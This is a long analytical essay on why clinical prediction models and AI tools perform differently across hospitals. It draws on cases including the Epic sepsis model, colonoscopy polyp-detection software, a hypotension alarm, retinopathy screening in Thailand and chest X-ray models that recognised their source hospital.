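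A prognostic model's discrimination can change between settings even when prevalence does not. Van Amsterdam simulated a screening program, a general practice and a hospital. With the parameters he chose, a perfectly calibrated prognostic model has an AUC of about 0.70 in the screening program, 0.65 in the general practice and 0.61 in the hospital. Average risk is one in three in both the practice and the hospital, so prevalence cannot explain the gap between them. The AUC is lower in the hospital because the simulated patients there resemble each other more, which makes them harder to rank. His simulated diagnostic model has an AUC of 0.76 in all three places, although prevalence rises from 20% to 50%.

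When a shared cause links the features to the outcome, both measures can change with the share of patients who have that cause. Suppose 10% of smokers have lung cancer and 30% have yellow fingers, compared with 1% and 2% of nonsmokers, and that yellow fingers are unrelated to cancer within each group. At a clinic where half the patients smoke, 9% of people with yellow fingers have cancer, and 27% of people with cancer have yellow fingers. At a clinic where a tenth of the patients smoke, those figures fall to 7% and 17%.

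When a hospital validates a prognostic model on its own patients, a lower AUC may only mean that those patients are more alike, but a marked change in calibration deserves investigation. A diagnostic model will probably need recalibration wherever prevalence differs, but a change in its AUC suggests that something besides prevalence has changed.

Van Amsterdam also argues that if a model's discrimination and calibration both stay the same across several sites, that is weaker evidence of robustness than if one had changed, because a real difference in case mix should have changed one of them. His claim that stability of both proves the sites were not meaningfully different is a little too strong, since he describes a case in which two changes in case mix cancel out and leave the AUC unchanged. Still, stable performance at five hospitals with similar patients provides little evidence about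 a sixth that serves a different population.

### How well the theory has been tested

Van Amsterdam tested the claim about discrimination on published models of cardiovascular disease. He started from a review that covered 2,030 validations of 1,382 models on new data, and kept the 1,170 validations, of 342 models, for which he had the AUC from both the original study and the validation. For each one he calculated

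*δ = (AUC₁ − AUC₀) / (AUC₀ − 0.5)*

where *AUC₀* is the original figure and *AUC₁* the new one. Because a useless model has an AUC of 0.5, *δ* expresses the change as a share of the model's advantage over guessing. A model that drops from 0.80 to 0.74 has lost a fifth of it.

If the theory is right, *δ* should vary more among prognostic models than among diagnostic ones. Its variance was 8.2 times as large among the prognostic models (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 15.1).

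The comparison is much weaker than it looks from the total of 1,170 validations, because only 16 of them tested diagnostic models, and there were only 11 such models. One or two unusual results could considerably change a variance calculated from 16 values. The diagnostic validations may also have used larger samples or more similar hospitals, either of which would reduce the variance whatever the causal direction. Van Amsterdam concedes that the evaluation was limited and that treating every diagnostic model as anti-causal may be too crude. The review contained no quantitative data on calibration, so he could not test that half of the theory.

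Newer evidence on calibration is less encouraging. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) studied prognosis for patients whose colorectal cancer had spread to the liver, and concluded that a model's calibration depends partly on the population. The researchers improved average calibration in outside groups of patients, apparently by correcting for *concept shift*, in which patients with the same recorded features fare differently in different places. Van Amsterdam's definition of case mix excludes concept shift. Such shift is likely when a model omits causes of the outcome that differ between sites, and the liver study notes that important determinants of survival in this disease remain unmeasured. The claim that prognosis preserves calibration is therefore safest for a model that includes every important cause that varies between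 sites, and few clinical models are certain to do so.

### Milder disease

In diagnosis, the assumption that a disease is either present or absent is weak because most diseases vary in severity, and severe disease is usually easier to detect. If tumors are smaller at one site than at another, the images of women with cancer will differ between the sites even when prevalence is the same, so sensitivity can't be expected to stay the same. Clinicians call this the *spectrum effect*.

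It can affect accuracy and benefit in opposite directions. In this invented example, half the cancers at the trial site are large, compared with a fifth at the target site:

| Sensitivity | Large tumors | Small tumors | Trial site | Target site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers alone | 90% | 50% | 70% | 58% |
| Readers with the tool | 95% | 65% | 80% | 71% |
| Gain in percentage points | 5 | 15 | 10 | 13 |

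A hospital that checked only the sensitivity of readers with the tool would get 71% instead of the trial's 80%, and might reject a tool that would do more good there than it did in the trial. This could easily happen at the American clinic that screens women every year, because its patients' tumors have had less time to grow since the last mammogram. If the trial reported results by tumor size, a hospital could reweight them to match its own mix of sizes, but it would need to know the sizes of all its cancers, including those its readers miss.

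In *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) trace the idea to a 1978 paper by David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein and explain why the effect is so common. Doctors often diagnose a disease when some underlying quantity, such as blood sugar, exceeds a cutoff. A test measures that quantity with some error and mostly misclassifies people close to the cutoff, so how often it errs depends on how many such people there are. In one of their simulations, lowering the average of that quantity across the whole population reduced prevalence and sensitivity and raised specificity, with changes of up to 30% in each.

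In their example, a family doctor is choosing a test for bacterial infection. About 10% of the doctor's patients with colds and sore throats have one. One study compared patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with patients from its orthopedic clinic, and reported 97% for both sensitivity and specificity. With those figures, a patient who tests positive has a 78% chance of a bacterial infection. A study in the general population found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%, which lowers the chance to 50%. Adjusting the hospital study for prevalence would not have revealed this difference, because the 78% is already based on the doctor's 10% prevalence.

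The effect also appears in large collections of real studies. *Variation of a test's sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence* (Leeflang, Reitsma and colleagues, 2013) found a statistically significant link between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity in 8 of 23 meta-analyses. Specificity tended to be lower where prevalence was higher, but sensitivity showed no consistent pattern. Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023) analyzed 6,909 studies and found that higher prevalence went with lower specificity and higher sensitivity, as in the simulation.

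The average effect is modest. Usher-Smith and colleagues estimate that specificity falls by 0.1% to 0.5% for each percentage point rise in prevalence. In the earlier example, a rise in prevalence from 0.6% to 3% would cut specificity from 95% to between 93.8% and 94.8%, and between 29% and 32% of flags would be correct, instead of the 33% expected if specificity stayed the same. Calculating from prevalence alone therefore gives a reasonable first estimate when nothing else is known. But a particular test can differ from the average, as the family doctor's example shows.

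Prevalence is probably more often a symptom of the problem than its cause. Leeflang and colleagues suggest that something else, such as the range of patients a clinic sees, affects prevalence, sensitivity and specificity together. *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* adds that sensitivity is not well defined until someone specifies the population. "The proportion of people with the disease who test positive" could refer to a study's sample, a country or all of humanity, and each may give a different number.

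Van Amsterdam acknowledges the spectrum effect as a limitation, and it may affect one of his examples. He suggests that a model that detects strokes on CT scans should keep its discrimination when it moves from an ordinary hospital to a stroke center that receives patients with stroke symptoms. But if referral favors patients with pronounced symptoms, the center's strokes may be larger and easier to see, which would change the spectrum as well as the prevalence.

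### One sepsis model in nine hospitals

Sepsis prediction shows that a model's performance can vary when the *comparison* patients change. Epic, an American electronic health record company, supplies hospitals with a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis. Patrick Lyons and colleagues evaluated its first version on more than 800,000 hospital encounters at nine connected US hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022. The model performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients, according to *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, a summary from a co-author's institute, the University of Michigan IHPI.

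The results for each hospital appear in a meta-analysis by Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*:

| Hospital | Encounters with sepsis | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12.0% | 0.54 |
| B | 12.1% | 0.56 |
| C | 4.0% | 0.72 |
| D | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| E | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| F | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| G | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| H | 6.5% | 0.60 |
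| I | 4.8% | 0.72 |

At hospital A, the model was barely better than chance. Van Amsterdam's theorem implies that a purely diagnostic model would have had the same AUC everywhere if only prevalence had differed. Lyons and colleagues offer a better explanation, that sepsis is hard to distinguish from the other problems of very sick patients. A fever and a fast pulse stand out among people recovering from minor surgery, but much less on a cancer ward.

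However, the sepsis rate alone is a poor predictor of a hospital's AUC. The correlation between the two is about −0.8 across all nine hospitals, but only about −0.2 without hospitals A and B. Hospital H had less sepsis than hospital E but a much lower AUC.

Patel and colleagues pooled these results with two studies from the University of Michigan and got an AUC of 0.65, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Epic told TechTarget that the studies in the meta-analysis mostly tested its first-generation models and that hospitals can adapt its current sepsis model to their own data.

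The newer version is clearly better, but its performance still varies between health systems. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, each of which had first tuned the model on its own past patients. The AUC ranged from 0.82 at the University of Michigan to 0.92 at MetroHealth, a safety-net hospital in Cleveland. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 on the model's 100-point scale, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37.

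Among the encounters that Wong and colleagues analyzed, sepsis flags were right more often at MetroHealth (20%) than at Michigan (13%), even though sepsis was less than half as common at MetroHealth (1.8% versus 4.1%). MetroHealth's patients without sepsis were easier to tell apart from those with it (specificity was 96%, compared with 83% at Michigan), and this outweighed the lower prevalence. A hospital that adjusted only for prevalence would have wrongly predicted that flags would be right less often at MetroHealth.

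Similar differences exist between the wards of one hospital. In *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance*, 95.1% of the clinical variables were significantly associated with sepsis in the emergency department, but only 37.7% in intensive care. Some of that gap may reflect different patient numbers, since significance is easier to reach in a larger group. Scores with fixed rules lost discrimination where their variables became less informative, while machine-learning models kept more of theirs.

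The patients at the same hospital can also change over time. University of Michigan IHPI's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports that alerts from the Epic model jumped at the start of the pandemic, even though the hospitals had fewer patients because they had canceled planned surgery.

### Local practices that leave traces in the data

Some of the variation in the sepsis results comes from staff routines. The updated Epic model's predictions are unreliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. This removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. How quickly staff draw blood therefore affects which patients the model can help, even when the case mix is the same.

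Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, argue that this kind of problem is so widespread that we should normally expect models to fail at new sites. The problem is also old. In 1961 Homer Warner built the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease, and it failed on data from elsewhere. Twenty years later Tim de Dombal, another pioneer, doubted that a diagnostic program built from one site's data could work at others.

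Lasko and colleagues separate failures that developers could have prevented from those that arise from clinical data. One preventable failure is *overfitting*, in which a model relies on patterns that occurred in its training data only by chance. Another is an information leak, as when the input data for a model that should predict sepsis show that doctors have already started antibiotics. Sites may also define the outcome differently. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* found that one model's discrimination varied substantially with the definition of sepsis.

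People can also use a model to answer a question it was not trained to answer. Researchers in the 1990s trained a model to predict which pneumonia patients would die under ordinary hospital care, and hoped to use it to decide whom to send home. Patients with asthma had a low death rate in the data because doctors tended to send them straight to intensive care, so a low predicted risk did not mean they would be safe at home.

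Careful development cannot remove the failures that come from the data. Lasko and colleagues include differences in the causes and subtypes of disease among the sources of these failures, but they give most attention to local practice. A health record reflects disease only through what staff chose to measure, when they measured it and with which instruments, all of which differ between hospitals. A powerful model can learn that a laboratory test was done on a weekend, that a particular doctor ordered it or that an X-ray came from a particular machine. Such facts may predict illness very well at one hospital but mean something else at another.

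Lasko and colleagues do not regard this as cheating. A radiologist also wants to know who ordered a scan and why. They expect that removing every unstable pattern would reduce accuracy too much, because almost everything in a health record depends on local practice. They propose splitting the model into a *process model* and a *disease model*. Each hospital trains its own process model on local data to estimate the patient's actual condition from the records. All hospitals share the disease model, which makes the prediction from that condition.

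Lasko and colleagues know of no complete implementation of their proposal, but an eye-disease system comes close. One network maps the layers of tissue in a scan, and another uses the map to recommend a referral. The system made referral errors in 5.5% of cases on scans from the type of machine it was trained on and 46% on scans from a different type. After the developers retrained only the mapping network for the new machine, errors fell to 3%. This worked because they knew which intermediate facts mattered and could label them. Nobody has an equivalent map for sepsis. Lasko and colleagues also know of no study that measures how much failure comes from local practice and how much from preventable mistakes, so their view that local practice drives many failures is an informed judgment.

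A study of childbirth in Israel traced one model's failure at a new hospital to a single measurement. Researchers trained models to predict emergency cesareans, using about 100,000 births at one hospital (A) and about 60,000 at another (B). One model used information available at admission, and it worked about equally well when moved from A to B or from B to A. The other added measurements taken during labor. When trained at A, this labor-progression model also worked well at B. But the version trained at B had an AUC of only 0.77 at A, compared with 0.84 at B, and did worse at A than the simpler admission model.

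The likely cause was *fetal head station*, a measure of how far the baby's head has descended through the pelvis. Staff judge it by examination, on a scale that runs from −3 to +3 in these data. Hospital A's staff used the whole scale, while most of hospital B's values lay between −2 and +2. That would explain why the failure went in only one direction. The training data from A included every value that B recorded, but the training data from B included few of the extreme values common at A. When the researchers aligned the two distributions at each stage of cervical dilation, the AUC at A rose to 0.82, which recovered most of the loss.

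In the same study, however, the model from A had an AUC of 0.86 at hospital B, while models trained on samples of 5,000 to 25,000 of B's own births reached only 0.80 to 0.83. A small hospital may therefore do better with a large hospital's model than with its own, provided both measure variables the same way. Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings on the performance of prediction*, consider consistent measurement of paramount importance for this reason.

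The difference in head station between the two Israeli hospitals probably lies in the measurement rather than in the patients, so reweighting the births by head station would add an error, as it would with breast density judged by eye. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) describes the same problem in a hypothetical sepsis model, whose inputs differ between institutions and need recalibrated measurements, not new weights. Staff at the two hospitals could settle which correction is right by explaining how they use the scale.

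## New care routines: when the model works but the benefit does not follow

Unlike the difference in measurement between the two Israeli hospitals, differences in care can remove a tool's benefit without making it any less accurate.

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel and looks for *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software watches the video and draws a box around anything that looks like one. Suppose (with invented numbers) that doctors in a trial miss 30 of every 100 adenomas when working alone. The software marks 20 of those 30, and the doctors accept 15 of the marks, so they find 15 more adenomas. At another hospital, doctors working alone miss only 15 of every 100. The software marks 10 of those, again two-thirds, but the doctors dismiss half of the marks and find only 5 more. If they also inspect the bowel less carefully because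 they expect the software to catch everything, and so miss 5 adenomas they would otherwise have found, the gain is zero.

### Polyp detection in trials and in practice

Researchers usually measure the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates get fewer cancers between examinations, about 3% fewer for each percentage point.

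The software almost certainly recognizes polyps. In some trials, patients have two colonoscopies in a row, so that the second reveals what the first missed. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* summarizes a meta-analysis by Soleymanjahi and colleagues, which found that the software reduced the share of adenomas missed in such trials from 35.3% to 16.1%.

*Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* (Shinozaki, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent collection of trials. It covers 48 randomized trials, 38,986 patients and 16 products. With Medtronic's GI Genius, the detection rate was 1.15 times the rate without the software (95% interval 1.08 to 1.22). Two other well-studied products had ratios of 1.18 and 1.26.

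Results in routine use have been less impressive. Stanford installed GI Genius in its largest outpatient endoscopy unit for three months and gave staff only the standard training (Ladabaum, Shepard and colleagues, 2023, *Computer-aided Detection of Polyps Does Not Improve Colonoscopist Performance*). Staff switched the software on in 97% of eligible colonoscopies, yet the detection rate was 40.1%, compared with 41.8% before.

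The same product has also had very different results across randomized trials. The table shows five of the eleven GI Genius trials in Shinozaki and colleagues, with Stanford for comparison.

| Setting | Year of publication | With GI Genius | Without | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, 3 centers | 2020 | 54.8% | 40.4% | +14.4 |
| UK, 12 centers | 2024 | 56.6% | 48.4% | +8.3 |
| US, 1 center | 2024 | 42.5% | 34.4% | +8.2 |
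| Spain, 6 centers | 2023 | 64.2% | 61.8% | +2.4 |
| Four European countries, 17 centers | 2024 | 32.7% | 36.6% | −3.9 |
| Stanford, not randomized | 2023 | 40.1% | 41.8% | −1.7 |

Some of this variation is chance, and some comes from differences between the patients. The Spanish trial enrolled people whose stool test had found blood, and the 17-center trial enrolled people with Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that greatly raises the risk of bowel cancer.

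A meta-analysis of eight nonrandomized studies, with 9,782 patients, found detection rates of 44% with computer-aided colonoscopy software and 38% without it. The ratio was 1.11, with an interval from 0.97 to 1.28, so the data are compatible with both no effect and the full effect seen in the trials. MDedge's *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Falls Short in Real-World Practice* reports the meta-analysis's conclusion that the software does not improve detection in ordinary practice, but the data do not support a claim that strong.

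The contrast with randomized trials shrinks further if we separate the trials by size of collaboration. Adding up the patient counts that Shinozaki and colleagues list gives these totals:

| Randomized trials | With software | Without | Difference in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 at a single center | 41.8% | 33.6% | 8.2 | 1.25 |
| 22 at several centers | 47.9% | 42.3% | 5.6 | 1.13 |

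Simple addition like this ignores differences between products and patients, but the multicenter ratio of 1.13 is close to the 1.11 from routine use. When Shinozaki and colleagues restricted their analysis to multicenter trials, only GI Genius still had a statistically significant benefit. No trial in an earlier review had favored the control group, according to the nonrandomized meta-analysis. Six of the 48 trials, all published since 2023, had a lower detection rate in the software group.

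A hospital that based its forecast on the first Italian trial would therefore expect far too large a gain. Around five points is a better guess for an average hospital, though results vary so much that a particular hospital could easily see no gain.

### Skill, novelty or study design?

The results may be weak because skilled endoscopists leave little for the software to find. Stanford's detection rate was already high. Hsu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, randomized 1,356 people at hospitals with high detection rates and showed only that the software did not harm detection. Detection rose significantly in one exploratory subgroup, and that gain came from tiny adenomas.

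But skill does not explain the Stanford result well. Ladabaum and colleagues divided their 24 endoscopists into thirds by past performance, and the software did little to close the gap between the lowest and highest thirds. If skill mattered greatly, beginners should also gain much more than experts. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* (Altal, Jadallah and colleagues, 2026) pooled five randomized trials and found a ratio of 1.17, about the same as in trials generally.

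Plotting each study's gain against its detection rate without the software cannot establish a ceiling, according to *Beyond White-Light Colonoscopy*, a review of ways to improve detection. The gain is the rate with the software minus the rate without it. If endoscopists happen to find few adenomas in a control group, the study will have both a low starting rate and a large gain, even if skill makes no difference. The same problem affects the comparison of single-center and multicenter trials above, because the single-center trials started from lower rates.

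Another explanation is that doctors behave differently in a trial. Endoscopists in most of these trials knew which patients had the software, and many knew what the researchers hoped to find. In *Randomized Controlled Trials in Medical AI* (2021), the philosophers of science Genin and Grote suggest that doctors may concentrate harder for a while because they feel they are competing with the software. The advantage would be real during the trial but would fade once the software became familiar.

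One Chinese trial tried to remove this effect by blinding the endoscopists. A second doctor watched the software on a separate screen and pointed out its marks with a laser. In the control group, the marks came from a sham program that highlighted bubbles, feces and other things that resemble polyps. The detection rate was 34% with the real software and 28% with the sham. Genin and Grote object that the sham distracted the control group, so the comparison may exaggerate the benefit. They would prefer a trial that gives every endoscopist help from the software but randomly varies the amount.

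Novelty alone cannot explain Stanford's result, since the software was new there too. Awareness of being in a study may be a better explanation, because Stanford's endoscopists did not know the researchers' hypotheses and nobody tried to influence how they worked.

The software can mark only what the camera shows, so an endoscopist who does not look behind the bowel's folds will miss polyps however good the software is. Watkins, Ladabaum and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring human–artificial intelligence interactions in a negative pragmatic trial*, suspect that endoscopists in the successful trials also exposed the bowel lining more thoroughly. If so, part of the measured effect came from more careful inspection, which a hospital would not get just by installing the software. Nobody measured this directly in the Stanford study, so it remains a hypothesis.

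The third explanation is the design of the studies. Without randomization, differences between patient groups can hide a benefit or create the appearance of one. Ladabaum and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing the change at the unit with GI Genius to the change over the same months at Stanford's other units. The odds of finding an adenoma were 1.14 times as high with the software, with an interval from 0.83 to 1.56. If GI Genius had raised Stanford's rate by the 15% typical of trials, from 41.8% to about 48%, the odds ratio would have been about 1.29, which is well inside that interval. The study therefore does not rule out an effect at Stanford as large as the one in trials.

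Randomized trials in everyday settings avoid the problem of unequal patients, and their results are mixed. The American trial in the table, *The Efficacy of Real-time Computer-aided Detection of Colonic Neoplasia in Community Practice* (Thiruvengadam, Solaimani and colleagues, 2024), found a gain of 8 points. *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting* reports 38.4% with another product and 37.7% without it at seven hospitals in Europe and Canada. In *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, ten examiners with more than ten years' experience reached 34.5% with a third product and 32.9% without it. The last two trials were too small to rule out a gain of five or six points.

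Much of the apparent conflict is probably statistical, because early single-center trials gave high estimates and later studies were often too small to distinguish a modest gain from none. Differences in how endoscopists work may explain some of the rest, but the evidence does not show how much.

Even when AI increases polyp detection, patients may not benefit as much as expected. HealthDay's *AI Does Not Improve Advanced Colorectal Neoplasia Detection Rate* describes the Spanish trial, in which doctors using the software found advanced growths in 34.8% of patients, compared with 34.6% without it. A meta-analysis reported in ACP Gastroenterology's *AI-assisted colonoscopy does not improve detection of advanced neoplasias* (2024) also found no improvement in detecting advanced growths. *Comparative Efficacy of Different AI Systems for Polyp Detection by Size* (Xu, 2026) found that almost all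 the extra polyps were 5 mm or smaller.

The estimate that each one-point rise in the adenoma detection rate goes with 3% fewer cancers comes from comparing doctors with each other, and a doctor who finds more adenomas than colleagues may also find more of the dangerous ones. If software adds only tiny adenomas, the same rise in the detection rate could prevent far fewer cancers. The extra detections also have a downside, because patients with more adenomas return for colonoscopy sooner.

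### Two trials of a blood-pressure alarm

The Hypotension Prediction Index is a commercial program that warns anesthesiologists before a patient's blood pressure falls too low during surgery. It analyzes the pressure wave from a sensor in an artery and outputs a number from 0 to 100. In the trials below, clinicians were supposed to act when the index reached about 85. *Hypotension* means a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg for at least a minute.

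Two randomized trials of the Hypotension Prediction Index, both published in 2020, had different results. Marije Wijnberge and colleagues randomized 68 patients at one hospital in Amsterdam. In one group, doctors used the index together with a guide to diagnosing the cause of hypotension and a treatment protocol. In the other group, the monitor ran under a cover. The first group had much less hypotension, according to OR Manager's *Effect of AI early warning system for intraoperative hypotension* (2020). Maheshwari, Shimada and colleagues (2020), in *Hypotension Prediction Index for Prevention of Hypotension*, randomized 214 patients and found no difference.

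The trials measured hypotension by how far blood pressure fell below 65 mmHg and for how long, averaged over the whole operation. If pressure is 5 mmHg below that threshold for 21 minutes of a four-hour operation, the result is 5 × 21 / 240, or about 0.44 mmHg. The table gives the medians from these trials and from a later one, *The Use of the Hypotension Prediction Index Integrated in an Algorithm*.

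| Trial | Patients | With the index | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wijnberge and colleagues, 2020 | 68 | 0.10 mmHg | 0.44 mmHg |
| Maheshwari and colleagues, 2020 | 214 | 0.14 mmHg | 0.14 mmHg |
| Later trial, 2021 | 99 | 0.16 mmHg | 0.50 mmHg |

Maheshwari and colleagues attribute their result partly to clinicians not acting on the alarms. Their protocol suggested a drug, fluids or continued observation after each alarm, but clinicians often did not follow it. When the researchers looked only at episodes in which clinicians intervened, patients whose doctors saw the index had less hypotension. This is only weak evidence for their explanation, because clinicians chose when to intervene and may have chosen the episodes that were easiest to treat.

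The table suggests another explanation. Patients whose doctors used the index had similar amounts of hypotension in all three trials, but control patients in the Maheshwari trial had less than a third as much as those in the other two. Anesthesiologists who already keep pressure that steady have little hypotension left to prevent, even if they respond to every alarm. The two explanations are compatible, since clinicians who prevent most hypotension anyway may also see less reason to act on a warning. This comparison is rough, though, because the patients and operations also differed between trials.

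Later studies mostly favor the index. *Predictive ability of hypotension prediction index and machine learning methods*, a meta-analysis, pooled 12 studies with 1,149 patients and found clearly shorter hypotension with the index, but also signs of publication bias. In *AcumenTM hypotension prediction index guidance for prevention and treatment of hypotension*, patients at 11 sites spent an average of 9 minutes below 65 mmHg, compared with 25 minutes among past patients in a registry. That study had no randomized control group, and the past patients' care may have differed in other ways.

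A successful care routine can also have side effects. In the 2021 trial, patients in the index group had more *high* blood pressure and received more phenylephrine, a drug that raises it. Some doctors may have treated predicted falls in pressure that would not have happened.

The prediction itself may not produce the benefit. Mulder, Harmannij-Markusse and colleagues compared the index with an ordinary alarm that sounds when current blood pressure drops below a chosen level, and found that the two predicted hypotension about equally well. A hospital might therefore get much of the benefit by setting its existing alarm a little higher and agreeing on what to do when it sounds. None of the three trials tested the index against that alternative.

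### Rejected photographs in Thai clinics

In the third case, many patients never got a result from the model. Google Health had developed a model that detects diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can cause blindness, from photographs of the back of the eye. In a 2020 paper that Genin and Grote discuss, Emma Beede and colleagues studied its use in eleven clinics in Thailand.

The program accepted only high-quality photographs to protect its accuracy. The lighting in many clinics was poor, and the program rejected more than a fifth of the images. Staff asked the affected patients to come back another day. Slow internet connections also made photographs difficult to upload.

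An accuracy figure that covers only accepted images can hide this problem. Suppose the program detects 90% of cases among the images it accepts, rejects a fifth of all patients' images, and half of the rejected patients never return. If the disease is as common in those patients as in everyone else, a tenth of all cases go unexamined, and the program detects 81% of cases overall. If none of the rejected patients return, it detects only 72%. Apart from the rejected fifth, these numbers are invented. The loss would be larger if eye disease makes a good photograph harder to take.

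The study by Beede and colleagues can show that an accurate program depended on a support factor, adequate light, that many of these clinics lacked. Direct observation in a few clinics is good evidence of this, and probably better than a trial that reported only the average effect. Because the study was not a randomized trial, it cannot show whether patients were better or worse off than under the previous system. It also cannot show how often the same problem would occur in other countries.

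Genin and Grote point out that a trial in such clinics could also have given a misleading result. If researchers analyzed only patients whose photographs the program accepted, the AI group would contain too many patients from well-equipped clinics, who are probably richer and healthier. Random assignment would not prevent this, because the selection happens afterwards. Researchers can avoid the problem by analyzing all patients in their randomly assigned groups, as MASAI did with the examinations that Transpara failed to process.

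### The pathway through the clinic

Some philosophers of medicine hold that statistics alone cannot justify a causal claim, and that researchers also need evidence of a mechanism. For a drug, the mechanism is a biological pathway. Genin and Grote argue that for an AI tool, researchers should look for "an institutional and procedural pathway", meaning how working with the tool changed the way clinicians diagnose and treat. They recommend combining trial statistics with the methods of sociologists and ethnographers, such as watching people work.

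This seems right for the tools discussed here, which affect patients only through what staff do. Biology still matters, because the value of finding a tiny adenoma depends on whether it would ever have become cancer. An AI trial's result therefore depends on both biological and institutional pathways, but only the institutional one is likely to change much when a tool moves to a hospital with similar patients.

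A tool's benefit can also change over time at one hospital. Genin and Grote note that a trial lasting a few weeks captures an unusual period. Doctors may be more alert than they normally are, which inflates the benefit, or they may not yet know the tool's weaknesses, which reduces it. Later they may learn to ignore the tool or to rely on it too much. Researchers can detect these changes by running longer trials and checking whether the gap between the groups grows or shrinks. The tool's users may also change in the long run, because doctors who train with it from the start may never develop the skill of those who first tested it.

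Whether a trial's results transport also depends on the mix of users. Genin and Grote describe an experiment in which dermatologists diagnosed skin cancer with the help of AI. Less experienced doctors often accepted advice that contradicted their own diagnosis, even when they had been confident, and they improved considerably. Experienced doctors improved only slightly, and when they dropped a confident diagnosis to follow the AI, the change was usually a mistake. A clinician's experience can therefore be an effect modifier, but many trials measure its effect poorly. Of the seven early AI trials that Genin and Grote reviewed, five had between four and eight clinicians each, however many patients took part.

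Knowing which features the models depend on would not have been enough to predict the results in this section. GI Genius presumably responded to the same features of a polyp at Stanford as in Italy, and the hypotension index analyzed the same kind of pressure wave in Amsterdam as in the Maheshwari trial. These similarities cannot by themselves explain why the results differed. Knowing the features may still help when combined with local facts. If the index mostly tracks current pressure, as the comparison by Mulder and colleagues suggests, it should add little where anesthesiologists already watch pressure closely, but a hospital can use that insight only if it knows how closely its own staff watch.

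Local knowledge would have been most useful in Thailand, where test photographs in each clinic would have revealed the lighting problem. A hospital considering the hypotension index could calculate from its own records how much hypotension its patients have now. If that figure were 0.14 mmHg, the hospital should not expect the benefit seen in Amsterdam.

Stanford had detailed records of every endoscopist's performance, and the researchers still expected AI software to raise detection rates in colonoscopy, but the group's rate did not improve. Watkins and colleagues then surveyed the endoscopists and interviewed 11 of them. More than 80% had been enthusiastic about AI before they tried it, so hostility does not explain the result, but no other single explanation emerged. Before they learned the results, 38% believed that the software had improved their own detection rate.

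Asking staff how a tool will affect their work is therefore a poor substitute for counting what they do with it, though Khosrowi suggests asking when nobody has tried the tool locally. But counting takes time. A hospital would need about 1,100 colonoscopies with the software and as many without it to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise from 42% to 48%. At the rate of Stanford's three-month test, just the colonoscopies with the software would take more than five months.

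## Must we know which features the model depends on?

A hospital that cannot spend months counting results might hope to judge from the model itself whether a trial result will hold there. If its staff knew which image features raise the score, they could check whether their own images contain them. A much stronger claim is that nobody is justified in applying a trial result to a new site without this knowledge. Many medical AI tools are *opaque*, meaning that neither their users nor their developers can say which input features drive the outputs. If the claim is right, a trial of an opaque tool is evidence only about the hospitals that took part.

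The argument for the claim has five steps:

1. A hospital is justified in transporting a trial result only if it has reason to believe that no difference between the sites changes the effect, apart from differences it has corrected for.
2. When a model has learned from data, any feature its output depends on could be such a difference.
3. The hospital must therefore know which features the output depends on.
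4. Nobody knows this for an opaque model.
5. So nobody is justified in transporting a trial result for an opaque model.

### Two models with the same trial result

Suppose the scanners in a trial sharpen the area around any dense spot, which leaves a faint halo that radiologists do not notice. No other hospital's scanners do this. Model A scores each image by how suspicious the spot looks. Model B averages that score with the strength of the halo. In the trial, the halo's strength always equals Model A's score, so both models give every patient the same score, and a trial of either would have the same result.

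With the scores from the earlier worked example and its threshold of 2, both models had a sensitivity of 84% in the trial. If they are moved to a hospital whose scanners leave no halo, Model A still flags 84% of patients with the disease. Model B's scores are all halved, so a spot has to look twice as suspicious to reach the threshold, and B flags only 16% of these patients.

A hospital that knows only the trial result has no more reason to expect model A to succeed than model B. This is a greater concern the more often real models resemble B, and early work on chest X-rays suggested that some do.

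### Chest X-ray models that recognized the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. A model trained on the first two sources had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those sources but 0.815 in Indiana.

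Part of the explanation is that 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861 for pneumonia. A separate network trained to recognize the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right, but most parts of an NIH image were enough on their own to identify its source.

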